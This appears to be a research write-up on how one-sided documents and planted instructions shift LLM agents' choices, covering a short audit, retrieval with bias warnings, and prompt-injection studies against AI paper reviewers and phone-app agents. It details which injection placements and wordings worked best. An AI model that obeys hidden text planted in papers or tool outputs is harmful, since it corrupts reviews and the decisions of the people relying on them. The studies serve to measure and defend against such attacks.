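### The five-document audit

Testing an agent on long one-sided feeds for every decision it might make requires many long runs. Usman proposed a short test instead, in which the agent sees five documents for one side and, in a separate run, five for the other. The test uses the difference between the agent's decisions in the two runs to predict what a long feed would do.

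In the feed version, the agent plays an undecided professional in their thirties who values evidence. Each turn shows five posts, and the agent likes, shares or skips each one and explains why in a sentence. It then answers six questions about a company's policies: how many days people must spend in the office, what to do with office space, where to hire, whether attendance should count in performance reviews, who may have exceptions, and how to build teams. Each question has an office-centric, a hybrid and a remote-centric option, scored 0, 1 and 2.

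effect = average score after office-centric documents − average score after remote-centric documents

The effect can range from −2 to +2. Zero means the two sets led to the same average decision, and a positive number means a backfire. Usman calculated the effect once with five documents and once with 45 others from the same pool.

Usman fixed the procedure before applying it to three model families held back for the test: LFM2.5 from Liquid AI, Granite 4 from IBM and Apertus from a group of Swiss institutions. An earlier attempt, which used free-text answers, had failed after 629 jobs. Usman kept its records separate and replaced it with one that forced every answer into a fixed format. Each cell in the table shows the effect of five documents, followed by the effect of 45.

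| Decision | LFM2.5 | Granite 4 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in the office | 0.00 / 0.05 | −0.95 / −1.00 | −0.90 / −0.85 |
| Office space | 0.20 / −0.30 | −0.25 / −0.55 | −0.65 / −0.85 |
| Where to hire | 0.00 / −0.15 | −0.50 / −0.30 | −0.15 / −0.30 |
| Performance reviews | −0.45 / −0.60 | −0.80 / −0.90 | 0.05 / 0.35 |
| Exceptions | 0.05 / 0.20 | 0.00 / −0.05 | 0.00 / −0.15 |
| Building teams | −0.15 / 0.00 | −0.90 / −0.90 | −0.05 / −0.35 |

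The rank correlation between the short and long tests was 0.855 across the 18 combinations of model and decision. Using the effect of five documents to predict the effect of 45 gave an average error of 0.167. The average error would have been 0.436 if the prediction were always no effect, and 0.369 if it were the average effect for each decision.

Part of the correlation arises because some models are generally easier to steer than others. Ranking the six decisions within each model gives a correlation of about .93 for Granite 4 and for Apertus, but only about .3 for LFM2.5. The short test could therefore identify which decisions were easiest to steer in Granite 4 and Apertus, whose choices shifted a lot. For LFM2.5, most effects were so small that chance could easily change their order.

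With 45 documents, 13 of the 18 combinations had what Usman counts as a material effect. The audit flagged nine of those 13 and none of the other five. A cutoff of 0.20 on both tests reproduces these counts. The four it missed were Apertus's decisions about hiring, performance reviews and teams, and LFM2.5's decision about exceptions. One of the nine it flagged, LFM2.5's decision about office space, went in the opposite direction from the prediction. A developer who tests only the flagged decisions would miss real weaknesses, so Usman recommends also running the full test on a sample of the others.

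Two of the material effects were backfires. After 45 documents, Apertus's decision about performance reviews moved 0.35 away from the favored side (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.55), and LFM2.5's decision about exceptions moved 0.20 away (0.05 to 0.40). About one of 18 such intervals should exclude zero by chance, so the smaller backfire in particular may be a fluke.

Granite 4's decision about office days shows how little the contrast can reveal about direction. The effect was −1.00 and the confidence interval had no width, so every pair of runs differed by exactly one step. If Granite's default was the hybrid option, one feed in each pair changed its choice and the other didn't. The contrast doesn't show which feed changed the choice, or whether it was the same feed in every pair.

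The measure is also coarse because it has only three options. A model that could decline to answer or rate its confidence might show a smaller effect, or one that these questions miss.

Increasing the feed from five documents to 45 moved the average effect across all seven open models only from −0.42 to −0.48. Five documents were enough to produce most of the shift, which helps both auditors and attackers. The comparison covers only those two amounts, so a single document might have nearly as much effect as five.

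All 18 tests concern one topic, remote work, and draw on one pool of invented posts. They show that a model's response to a few posts predicts its response to more posts of the same kind. They did not test whether it also predicts the model's response to medical evidence or product reviews. The open models in the audit were mostly small, with about 4 to 20 billion parameters, and ran in compressed form. Usman worked alone and no other group has reported a replication, though the published plans and records make one easier. The records also show that, after the runs had finished, Usman corrected the code for analyzing the matched controls.

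### Retrieved documents and a warning

In the feed experiments, the agent wrote a reaction to every post, and those reactions may have influenced its position. Usman therefore gave the seven models all the documents at once as a file of search results, with no scrolling and no reactions. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works this way, with software looking up relevant documents and adding them to the model's prompt.

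One-sided selection still moved all the models, five of the seven further than the feed had. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, went from −0.83 with the feed to −1.02 with the file. LFM2.5 moved little in either case. The models ranked similarly in both settings by how easily they were steered (correlation .750, one-sided p = .033). The main exception was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was the second easiest to steer with the feed but the fifth easiest with the file.

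The short feed audit did not pass the same test. Its correlation with the effect of the retrieved documents was .631, with a p-value of .071. With only seven models, a correlation has to be very high to be significant, so the result leaves open whether the audit works for retrieval. Usman advises developers of retrieval systems to build the short audit from retrieved documents instead.

The experiment also included a warning that an untrusted ranking system had chosen the documents, perhaps to overrepresent one viewpoint on purpose. The warning told the model to judge each claim on its merits. Without the warning, the average effect of one-sided selection was about 0.60 in size. The warning reduced it by 0.025, which is compatible with chance (p = .281). OLMo 3 accounted for all of that reduction. Across the other six models, small decreases and increases in the effect canceled out.

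This overturned another finding from May, when disclosing the ranking had seemed to help. It also bears on the idea that models react against content they recognize as manipulation. The warning stated the possible bias outright, so the models did not have to detect it, and most followed the documents anyway. A model may still react more strongly to manipulation it detects for itself.

A balanced file also shifted the models' decisions, by an average of 0.12 to 0.48 depending on the model, compared with their answers without any evidence. Some of this is random variation, since the calculation counts every difference as positive. Even so, a balanced feed is a poor substitute for a measured default, which is why the missing baseline in May mattered. For example, one-sided selection moved LFM2.5's decisions by only 0.11 on average, but a balanced file moved them by 0.36. The model seems to respond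 more to the presence of the documents than to the side they take, so calling it resistant would be misleading.

### OpenAI's Codex agents

Usman ran a separate study of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with three tiers of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna). Each decision came from a fresh session with low reasoning effort and no tools or browsing. None of the 18 combinations of tier and decision showed a significant effect with 45 documents.

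The correction for 18 tests makes that result look more clear-cut than the data are. Sol's decision about performance reviews moved by −0.40 (confidence interval −0.60 to −0.20), with a p-value of about .008 before correction and .149 after. Luna's decision on the same question also moved by −0.40. These may well be real effects on one question, although most of the other shifts were close to zero.

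Five documents moved the Codex agents much more than 45 did. Luna's effects ranged from −0.65 to −0.75 in the five-document test and from −0.05 to −0.40 in the 45-document test. The two tests ranked the combinations almost identically, with a correlation of .951, but the shorter test greatly overstated the effects. For Sol and Luna, using its results to predict those of the longer test gave an average error of 0.38, while predicting no effect would have given an error of only 0.12. An auditor could use the shorter test to decide which decisions to examine first, but not to estimate how far a long one-sided file would move them.

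It isn't clear why more documents had less effect. Forty-five documents that all argue for one side may look more suspicious than five, which would fit the explanation that models react against apparent manipulation, but Usman did not test this. The experiment also measured the whole product, so the cause could be the model's size, its training, OpenAI's instructions to the agent or the software around it.

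### Why updating on evidence is not itself a fault

Letting an agent search is useful only if the documents it finds can change its answer. Usman therefore identifies the failure as unmeasured sensitivity to a biased sample, and does not treat every shift as an error.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence, makes the difference precise. It adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio to the prior log-odds of a hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true. Suppose an agent wants to know whether 80% or 50% of employees favor office work, and it reads five posts that all favor it. If the posts are a random sample, the probability that all five favor office work is 0.8⁵, or 33%, in the first case and 0.5⁵, or 3%, in the second. The ratio is about 10.5, so the agent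 should raise its log-odds for the 80% hypothesis by ln 10.5, or about 2.35.

Now suppose a ranker shows only posts in favor of office work, whatever most employees think. The agent was certain to see five such posts, so the likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent should learn nothing from the count. The posts are the same in both examples, so the agent can't tell from the individual posts which calculation to use.

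A sound reason to keep an office remains sound even when the selection of posts is biased. An agent that heeded the warning perfectly would therefore ignore how many posts it saw on each side, but might still change its mind because of their arguments. Usman's examples give few sound reasons. They assert, without data, that offices encourage collaboration or that remote work suits people's lives. A large remaining shift is harder to defend for posts like these than it would be for a set of careful studies.

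Even if an agent identifies its sample as biased, it can't recover the documents that the ranker withheld. Usman therefore recommends changing the system that supplies the evidence, for example by retrieving documents from more varied sources and through independent routes.

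## When the default leaves no room to move

If a model already picks an option 95% of the time, content that promotes that option can raise the rate by at most 5 percentage points. This limit is the simplest explanation for a difference in effect between content that promotes the default and content that opposes it, because it requires no assumption about how the model treats manipulation.

### The same push at different defaults

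Suppose some injected content always adds 1.5 to the log-odds of its target, which multiplies the odds by about 4.48. An option with a rate of 50% has odds of 1, so the push raises its odds to 4.48 and its rate to about 82%. An option at 95% has odds of 19. A push toward it raises the odds to about 85 and the rate to 98.8%, while an equal push toward its rivals lowers the odds to 4.24 and the rate to about 81%.

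| Default rate of the option | After a push toward it | Change in points | After a push away from it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.8% | +31.8 | 18.2% | −31.8 |
| 80% | 94.7% | +14.7 | 47.2% | −32.8 |
| 95% | 98.8% | +3.8 | 80.9% | −14.1 |
| 99% | 99.8% | +0.8 | 95.7% | −3.3 |

At a default of 95%, the push looks almost four times as strong against the default as with it, although the pushes in the two directions are equal by construction. At a default of 99%, the push looks weak in both directions. At a default of 95%, only a push of more than 2.94 would change the greedy answer.

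A natural starting assumption is that injected content shifts the log-odds of an option by the same amount whatever the default. A language model computes a score for each possible token, then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. If injected content adds 1.5 to one option's score and leaves the others unchanged, that option's log-odds rise by exactly 1.5, whatever they were before. But the same sentence may not add the same amount at every default. If it adds less when the model strongly prefers another option, the limit on the rate does not fully explain how the model's choices shift.

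### Three things called saturation

The arithmetic above concerns saturation in the sense of a choice rate at its limit. Researchers also use the term when a model gives the same answer whatever it reads, as Gemma 4 did in all 300 of Usman's controlled runs. The term can also mean a dose plateau, where adding more injected content has no further effect even though the choice rate is far from 100%.

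If a model already chooses its default as often as possible, a failed push toward that default is not evidence of resistance, and the model may still be easy to push the other way. A model that gives the same answer whatever the input doesn't move in either direction. A dose plateau is not evidence about direction, because it comes from comparing different amounts of the same push.

A model that almost always gives the same answer can produce the same data as one that always does. If a model never picks the target in 50 trials, its true rate of picking the target could still be as high as about 7%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, about one in 40 sets of 50 trials would include no target picks.

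Suppose a push against the default raises the target's true rate from 0.1% to 2%. This is a log-odds shift of 3.0, twice the push in the table, but there is still a 36% chance that the model won't pick the target in any of 50 trials. The experimenter would then record 0 out of 50 both before and after, as if the model had ignored the content. Ruling out a true rate above 1% would take about 300 trials without a pick. Reading the model's probabilities is quicker when they are available.

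Another check is to change something that should affect the answer, such as the quality of the product or paper. If the model still gives the same answer, it is not resisting manipulation in any useful sense.

### Reviewers that already accept most papers

AI peer review offers real examples of a rate at its limit and of a nearly constant answer. Some scientists paste the manuscripts they should be reviewing into a chatbot, and in 2025 several papers posted online were found to contain hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) tested whether such instructions work, using 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine learning conference.

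Ten models reviewed the papers using the conference's rating scale, which allows only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The prompt told them that the conference accepts fewer than 25% of papers. Keuper then placed a short passage before the paper that called it good and asked for high scores, or a mirrored passage that called it bad and asked for low ones. The table gives the percentage of ratings of 6 or more, which count as acceptances, and the percentage that were not on the scale.

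| Model | No injection | Positive injection | Negative injection | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98 | 99 | 47 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 94 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 90 | 42 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 | 56 |
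| Qwen3 32B | 12 | 14 | 17 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 70 |

The first six models accepted at least 85% of the papers without injection, compared with 43% for the human reviewers. The positive passage raised their acceptance rates by an average of 5 percentage points, and the negative one lowered them by 78. Testing only the positive passage could have made these models look robust.

GPT-5 mini was the only model to start near the middle, and the two passages pushed it to opposite limits, shifts of 46 and 54 points. Because it could move no further, the shifts would be similar even if one passage were much stronger than the other. Log-odds don't solve this problem, since they are infinite at both limits.

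The acceptance rate also doesn't reflect rating changes among papers that were already accepted. A paper whose rating rises from 6 to 10 counts as accepted both times, so Mistral Medium's ratings could have risen a lot while its acceptance rate rose by one percentage point. Average ratings would have more room to rise than acceptance rates do.

Ministral 8B allows a closer test because its acceptance rates stayed away from 0% and 100%. The negative passage lowered its log-odds of acceptance by 2.4. An equal shift in the other direction would have raised acceptance from 89% to about 99%, but the positive passage raised it only to 90%. The model's invalid ratings may have capped acceptance at about 93%, which would explain much of the gap. The negative passage may also have been more persuasive than the positive one.

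Neither passage had much effect on the last three models in the table. Their acceptance rates could have risen by at least 86 points, so the upper limit can't be why the positive passage failed. These models also gave invalid ratings, most often a 4, for more than half of the papers, and their summaries were poor. Keuper suggests that following instructions precisely may make models easier to manipulate. If so, the passages had little effect on these three because they were bad at the task. Invalid ratings alone don't make a model immune, though, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave nearly as many and its acceptance rate still fell by half.

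A score that seldom varies can give a similar false impression of robustness. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) ran four AI review systems on 50 rejected papers, with and without planted text. The planted text raised the average score from AgentReview, which simulates a panel of reviewers, by only 0.43 points, from 5.68 to 6.11. Teo and colleagues attribute the small increase to AgentReview's scoring, which mostly stays between 4 and 6. When they had GPT-4.1 infer scores from the wording of the same reviews, the increase was 1.68 points, so the planted text had changed the reviews much more than AgentReview's own scores showed.

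AgentReview's increase was not small relative to the spread of its scores. Its scores for the untouched papers had a standard deviation of 0.36, and the planted text raised them by 1.2 standard deviations. Scores from a system called AI Reviewer rose by 1.32 points, but that was only 1.1 standard deviations. AgentReview was also poor at telling good papers from bad. Across three conferences, the scores inferred from its reviews had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.20 with those of human reviewers.

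The team's own system had the smallest average change in the study, 0.26 points, but for a different reason. Lower scores for some papers probably offset higher scores for others. The system detected the planted text in eight of the 50 papers and treated most of those cases as serious ethical violations, and the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.67 to 2.10.

### Choosing papers that leave room

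Experimenters often use rejected papers to leave the model room to raise its scores, but a model may still rate such papers highly. In a small pilot for *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o review two rejected papers five times each. The average ratings were 8.3 and 8 out of 10. With a hidden request for a positive review, they were 8.7 and 8. The team concluded that it could not attribute any effect to the hidden text, because the reviews were already so positive without it.

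A newer benchmark selects papers by the model's own score instead. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review 898 papers from three conferences, with and without a hidden instruction to be positive. They count the effect on ratings only for papers that the model first scored below 8. This leaves room for an increase, but the counted papers differ from model to model. For ICLR 2025, they include 96% of the papers for GPT-5.4 but under 3% for Llama 3.3 70B. That is about eight papers for Llama, so a success rate of 37.5% means three of them moved.

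Papers selected for a low first score will also tend to score higher on a second review without any tampering, because of regression to the mean. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of pattern in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, a study of ordinary rhetoric without hidden commands. Two models rewrote 120 submissions in opposite ways, for example by giving favorable comparisons more or less emphasis, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Five models, including one of the two rewriters, then reviewed the originals and the rewrites.

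With more emphasis on the evidence, papers that first scored 1 to 3 gained 1.05 points on average, while those that first scored 8 to 10 lost 0.19. The researchers say this may partly reflect the limits of the scale and regression to the mean. Most combinations had only one review per manuscript, which makes regression to the mean more likely.

Comparing the two opposite rewrites of a paper largely removes the problem, because both start from the same first score. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the papers and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reviewed them, papers that had first scored 6 or 7 gained 1.21 points with more emphasis on the evidence and 0.36 with less. This suggests that part of both gains had nothing to do with the direction of the rewrite. The two versions differed by 0.86 points, compared with only 0.23 among papers that had first scored 8 to 10, as one would expect near the top of a scale. The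 group that first scored 6 or 7 had only 14 papers, so its figures are rough, but across the whole study the direction of the rewrite also mattered most in the middle of the scale.

### More content without more effect

An attack's effect can plateau as the dose increases, even when the model's choices still have plenty of room to shift. In *DIBench*, Hu, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps by looking at the screen and must choose among listed items, such as meals or hotels. In three simulated apps, they planted text in an item's title, its cover image, or both. They tried two attack texts on two models, each running in four agent programs, giving 16 comparisons between the title alone and the title plus the cover.

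Adding the cover raised the success rate in seven comparisons and lowered it in nine, for an average drop of about 1 point. The largest drop was from 48.8% to 34.2%, for Qwen3-VL in a program called Mobile-Agent-E. The largest rise was from 19.1% to 28.5%, for Qwen2.5-VL in Mobile-Agent-V2 with the other attack text. The paper gives no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

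The upper limit on the success rate doesn't explain this plateau, since all 16 success rates for the wider coverage were below 50%. The counting rule does lower that limit somewhat, because a run counts as a success only if the agent picks the target with the attack and did not pick it in a matching run without the attack. An attack that pushes the agent toward an item it always picks could therefore never count as a success.

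The agents' choices also had room to shift because the agents often chose nothing by default. Qwen3-VL in Mobile-Agent-E picked an item in 48.5% of runs without an attack and in 86.6% with the stronger of the title attacks. The attack seems to have turned many runs that would have ended without a choice into picks of the target, while diverting comparatively few picks from other items.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra text may be redundant or harder to read in the cover image, but they did not test either explanation. Adding the cover changed both the amount of planted text and its location, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

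Li, Xiong and colleagues varied only the amount of text, by repeating a hidden instruction in papers that Gemini 3 Flash had first scored below 8. One copy raised the ratings of 58% of the papers, while three, five, seven and nine copies raised the ratings of 47%, 52%, 48% and 51%, respectively. These percentages correspond to a sample of about 79 papers, so each has a margin of error of about 11 points. Repeating the instruction didn't visibly raise more ratings, but the figures are too imprecise to show that it made the instruction less effective.

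Repeating the instruction in the same place stopped raising more ratings, but other changes still did. Placing a single copy at the end of the paper instead of a quarter of the way through increased the share of raised ratings from 58% to 91%, and a differently worded instruction raised every rating. An auditor therefore could not conclude that the model had reached its limit just because repeating the instruction had no further effect.

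Repeated rewriting also raised scores by less each time. When Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote papers to be more persuasive in every way that Li, Wang and colleagues studied, the average score under the standard review prompt rose by 0.29 points after the first round and by a total of 0.41 after the second. A third round added little, although the average was still well below the maximum of 10.

### Failures with room to spare

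If saturation is the whole explanation, a push toward the default choice should change the rate of that choice by fewer percentage points as the default rate approaches 100%, and an equal push away from it should change the rate by more. The two shifts should be the same size in log-odds. Making the choice harder, so that the default rate falls toward 50%, should make the effect of the push toward the default visible again.

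In several cases in the *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* benchmark, content fails to overcome the default despite ample room to move, so the upper limit cannot explain the failure. The table shows results for ICLR 2025, in percent. The second and third columns of figures count only the papers that the model first scored below 8.

| Model | First scored below 8 | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
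| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91 | 14 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 26 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | 74 | 63 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had room to raise the scores of most papers but seldom did so. Some of their increases may be random variation, since the benchmark has no control in which the model reviews the same clean paper twice. Gemini 3 Flash had far fewer papers left to raise but raised about three quarters of them, so the room a model has to raise scores evidently does not predict how far its scores will move.

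GPT-4o mini's scores also had a similar kind of room to rise at all three conferences, because the benchmark always excludes papers that start at 8 or above. But the hidden instruction raised 96% of the eligible scores for NeurIPS 2022, 92% for ICLR 2023 and only 26% for ICLR 2025. Li, Xiong and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The instruction may influence a review even when the score stays the same. GPT-5.4 listed fewer weaknesses in 34% of its reviews of the eligible ICLR 2025 papers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 40%. But this number can also fall by chance, and the benchmark does not report how often it rose.

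Very firm defaults could still explain some of these failures. A push of 1.5 in log-odds raises a target's probability from 1% to only about 4%, even though it has 99 points of room to rise. The benchmark ran every model at temperature 0, so its results show which score a model gave but not how close it came to giving a higher one. GPT-5.4 may have assigned much higher probabilities to its low scores than Gemini 3 Flash did, in which case equal pushes would have changed fewer of them. Or the hidden instruction may have pushed GPT-5.4 less. Comparing the probabilities of the possible scores with and without the instruction would help distinguish these explanations.

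For GPT-5 mini, the effect of an adversarial input depends on its content as well as on the model's default. Keuper's positive passage raised the model's acceptance rate from 54% to 100%, while the hidden instruction in the newer benchmark raised only 14% of its eligible scores for ICLR 2025. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used the same model to review 1,441 papers. General instructions to be positive raised its ratings only modestly, although the ratings had room to rise further. Instructions aimed at particular parts of the review, such as the rating or the list of weaknesses, changed the ratings substantially.

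Keuper's passage may have worked better because it came directly before the paper in the prompt, where the model could have treated it as the reviewer's own words. The newer benchmark's hidden instruction was inside the document and told the model to ignore earlier instructions, which is a familiar sign of an attack. The studies also used different papers and review prompts, so comparing them doesn't show which difference was responsible.

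## When a strong prior outweighs the injected content

When an attack fails even though the model's choice had ample room to shift, the model's existing preference may be the reason. Prior dominance, the hypothesis that a stronger preference leaves contrary content with less influence, can mean two things. The model may start so far from the target that a shift of ordinary size doesn't change its choice, or it may give the content less weight because the content contradicts its preference. A firm default gives real protection only in the second case, since in the first, enough content will overturn any default.

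### Two versions of prior dominance

Write L₀ for the log-odds of the target option without the injected content and L₁ for its log-odds with the content.

weak version: L₁ = L₀ + c

strong version: L₁ = L₀ + c × w(L₀)

In the weak version, the push c depends on the content but not on the default. In the strong version, c is multiplied by a weight w, which is 1 when the model has no preference or already favors the target and shrinks toward 0 as the model's preference against the target grows. The hypothesis leaves the rate of shrinkage open, so the table uses w = 1 / (1 + |L₀|/2) as an example, with c = 3.

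| Target's default rate | L₀ | Rate with content, weak version | Push left in strong version | Rate with content, strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 95% | 3.00 | 95% |
| 20% | −1.39 | 83% | 1.77 | 60% |
| 5% | −2.94 | 51% | 1.21 | 15% |
| 1% | −4.60 | 17% | 0.91 | 2% |

Success falls as the default gets firmer in both versions, so that pattern isn't evidence for the strong one. A single test at a default rate of 5% wouldn't distinguish them either, because a success rate of 15% could mean that the model discounted a push of 3 log-odds units or that it gave full weight to a push of 1.21. The experimenter has to try the same content at several defaults or make the content stronger. At a default rate of 1%, doubling the full push from 3 to 6 raises the success rate to 80% in the weak version but only to 6% in the strong one.

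In the weak version, equal pushes toward and away from the default shift the log-odds equally, and any asymmetry in the choice rate arises because the rate saturates near 0 and 1. In the strong version, a push away from the default shifts the log-odds less than an equal push toward it.

Bayes' rule prescribes the weak version for a choice between two options, because the likelihood ratio does not depend on the reader's prior. A model that keeps a firm answer despite weak contrary evidence may therefore be weighing the evidence correctly. In the strong version, the reader also discounts evidence because it disagrees with the prior, which in effect counts the prior twice.

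### Learned facts against documents

Most research on priors uses factual questions, where the model has learned one answer and a text in its prompt gives another. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a persuasion score, which measures how much a text changes the model's distribution over answers:

persuasion score = Σ p(a | text) × ln [p(a | text) / p(a)]

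The sum runs over all possible answers a, and the persuasion score is 0 if the text changes nothing. The susceptibility score of an entity, such as a person or a city, is the average persuasion score of many texts for a question about that entity.

They computed these scores for six open Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 122 kinds of question about real and invented entities. In the model they studied most closely, entities that probably appeared often in its training data had lower susceptibility scores. Texts that mentioned the entity were more persuasive than texts that didn't.

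The finding about familiar entities is consistent with prior dominance, but also with the injected content keeping its full weight. If there are only two answers, content that raises the target answer's log-odds by 3 gets a persuasion score of 0.50 when the target starts at 50%, but only 0.04 when it starts at 0.1%, even though the content has the same weight in both cases. The score also ignores direction, so a text that backfires can count as persuasive. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a text shifts the model's original answers toward a chosen distribution.

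In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how a document's influence relates to the model's confidence. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, and changed the answer in the accompanying document by amounts ranging from slight to absurd. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. These rates are dated because the models are from 2024, but few later studies have measured confidence on so many questions.

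For three models whose token probabilities are available, Wu and colleagues grouped the answers by how probable the model's own answer had been and fitted a straight line. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. Prior dominance predicts this pattern, but again the pattern does not favor the strong version, because with two possible answers, a constant push of 3 would produce a drop of about 4 points per 10 when fitted the same way. The straight line also hides the shape of the curve, which in the weak version is nearly flat at first and steep above about 80% confidence.

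The models also followed a document less often the further its value was from the correct one. On the maximum dose of one drug, for example, GPT-4o dropped its own answer of 20 mg when the document listed 45 mg, but kept it when the document listed 300 mg. A model that is more accurate on a subject may be both more confident and better at detecting implausible numbers, and the effects of confidence and plausibility are hard to separate when every question has its own document.

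GPT-4 followed documents less often when the prompt allowed it to use its own judgment than when the prompt demanded strict adherence. Under the more permissive prompt, the rate also fell faster as the model's confidence rose. A document's influence therefore depends partly on the developer's instructions, and comparing defaults alone would miss this.

### Moving the prior and keeping the content

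A better test changes how strongly the model prefers an option while keeping the injected content fixed. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, after showing it up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations, to make the persona more or less likely regardless of the examples.

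Their formula for the answer that matches the persona is

log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of examples. The constants a, γ and α come from fitting the formula to the model's answers. When α is between 0 and 1, each additional example adds less than the one before.

The formula describes the weak version, in which the examples' effect grows more slowly than their number. Steering changes the starting point, but the examples keep the same weight γ. Under the strong version, the examples should count for less once steering has pushed the model away from the persona. The formula leaves this out, yet it predicted the answer rates at steering strengths that the researchers had excluded from the fit, with a correlation of 0.98.

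This experiment is the most direct test of the weak version discussed here, but it leaves some room for doubt. A correlation between probabilities is insensitive at the extremes, where the strong version would show most clearly. For example, rates of 1% and 0.1% are close as probabilities but differ by 2.3 in log-odds. For some personas that the model took up more readily, the rate rose more sharply or leveled off sooner, so the examples may not carry the same weight for every persona. The examples also looked like the assistant's own earlier answers, and a model might treat a stranger's text differently.

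The formula also gives the number of examples at which the two answers become equally likely:

N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5 and there is no steering. A model that starts at log-odds of −2 needs 4 examples to reach the tipping point, and one that starts at −4 needs 16. Doubling the strength of the default quadruples the number of examples needed. Each example has the same effect at either starting point, but an attacker who counted examples could easily conclude that the model was discounting them because of its prior.

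### Turning the weight of the content up and down

The strong version requires something in the model that reduces the weight of contrary content, and models do seem to have an adjustable weight of this kind. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models a false statement, such as a wrong capital for France, and told them either to rely on it or to ignore it. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a single direction in the activations that controlled whether the model relied on the statement or ignored it.

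The researchers then removed the instruction and set the value along this direction by hand. A version of the model trained for the task answered 83% of the questions correctly under both settings, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same direction also worked in the ordinary version without that training, which answered 73% correctly under both settings, and the researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 and Mistral models. The weight a model gives the context can therefore change while the stored fact stays the same. Their experiments did not test whether a firm prior reduces that weight by itself.

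In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the attention that planted instructions received in 90 real attacks on an agent. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next step. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-27B and read the instructions in its tools' outputs. The attack succeeded in 28 cases, partly succeeded in 30 and failed in 32. In layers 31 to 47, the planted text received more attention in the successes than in the failures.

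The researchers blocked this attention to test whether it caused the successful attacks. Blocking it in layers 31 to 47 reversed 9 of the 28 successes, compared with 4 for earlier layers and 3 for later ones. With so few cases, the difference between 9 and 4 could be due to chance. Most of the attacks still worked, perhaps because the model had already picked up information from the planted text in the earlier layers.

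Increasing the attention had a larger effect. Adding 10 to the attention scores of the planted text changed the agent's tool calls in 15 of the 32 failures. The model exponentiates these scores, so adding 10 multiplies the text's weight by about 22,000 before rescaling. The tool calls did not change in the other 17 cases, so low attention to the planted text in these layers cannot fully explain why those attacks failed. A strong preference against the requested action is one possible explanation, though such an extreme intervention may also disrupt the model in other ways.

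Chen and colleagues also found that the model's next-token predictions were confident in successes and failures but uncertain in the partial cases. They interpret this as a threshold that the planted text has to cross. The weak version predicts the same pattern without a special threshold, because log-odds far from zero mean a confident prediction. The study sorted its cases by outcome, not by the strength of the default, so it can't show whether a stronger default draws attention away from contrary text.

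### Opposing advice can count for more

The strong version predicts that a model should give less weight to advice that contradicts its answer than to advice that supports it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found the reverse. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city and recorded its confidence in each answer. They then hid Gemma's first answer and asked again, this time telling it what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could pair any advice with any question.

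Bayes' rule gives the ideal change in confidence for each trial. On average, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence in its first answer by 2.58 times the ideal amount, and supporting advice by 1.10 times. Saturation can't easily explain the gap, because the ideal change also gets smaller as confidence nears 100%.

Ratios like these can be erratic when the ideal change is close to zero. Gemma's switching points are easier to interpret. These are the initial confidence levels, shown in the table, at which it changed its answer half the time after opposing advice. An ideal reader would switch whenever its confidence was below the adviser's accuracy. The last two columns convert Gemma's and the ideal reader's switching points into log-odds, which gives the size of the push.

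| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point | Ideal push | Gemma's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% | 0 | 1.21 |
| 60% | 60% | 92% | 0.41 | 2.44 |
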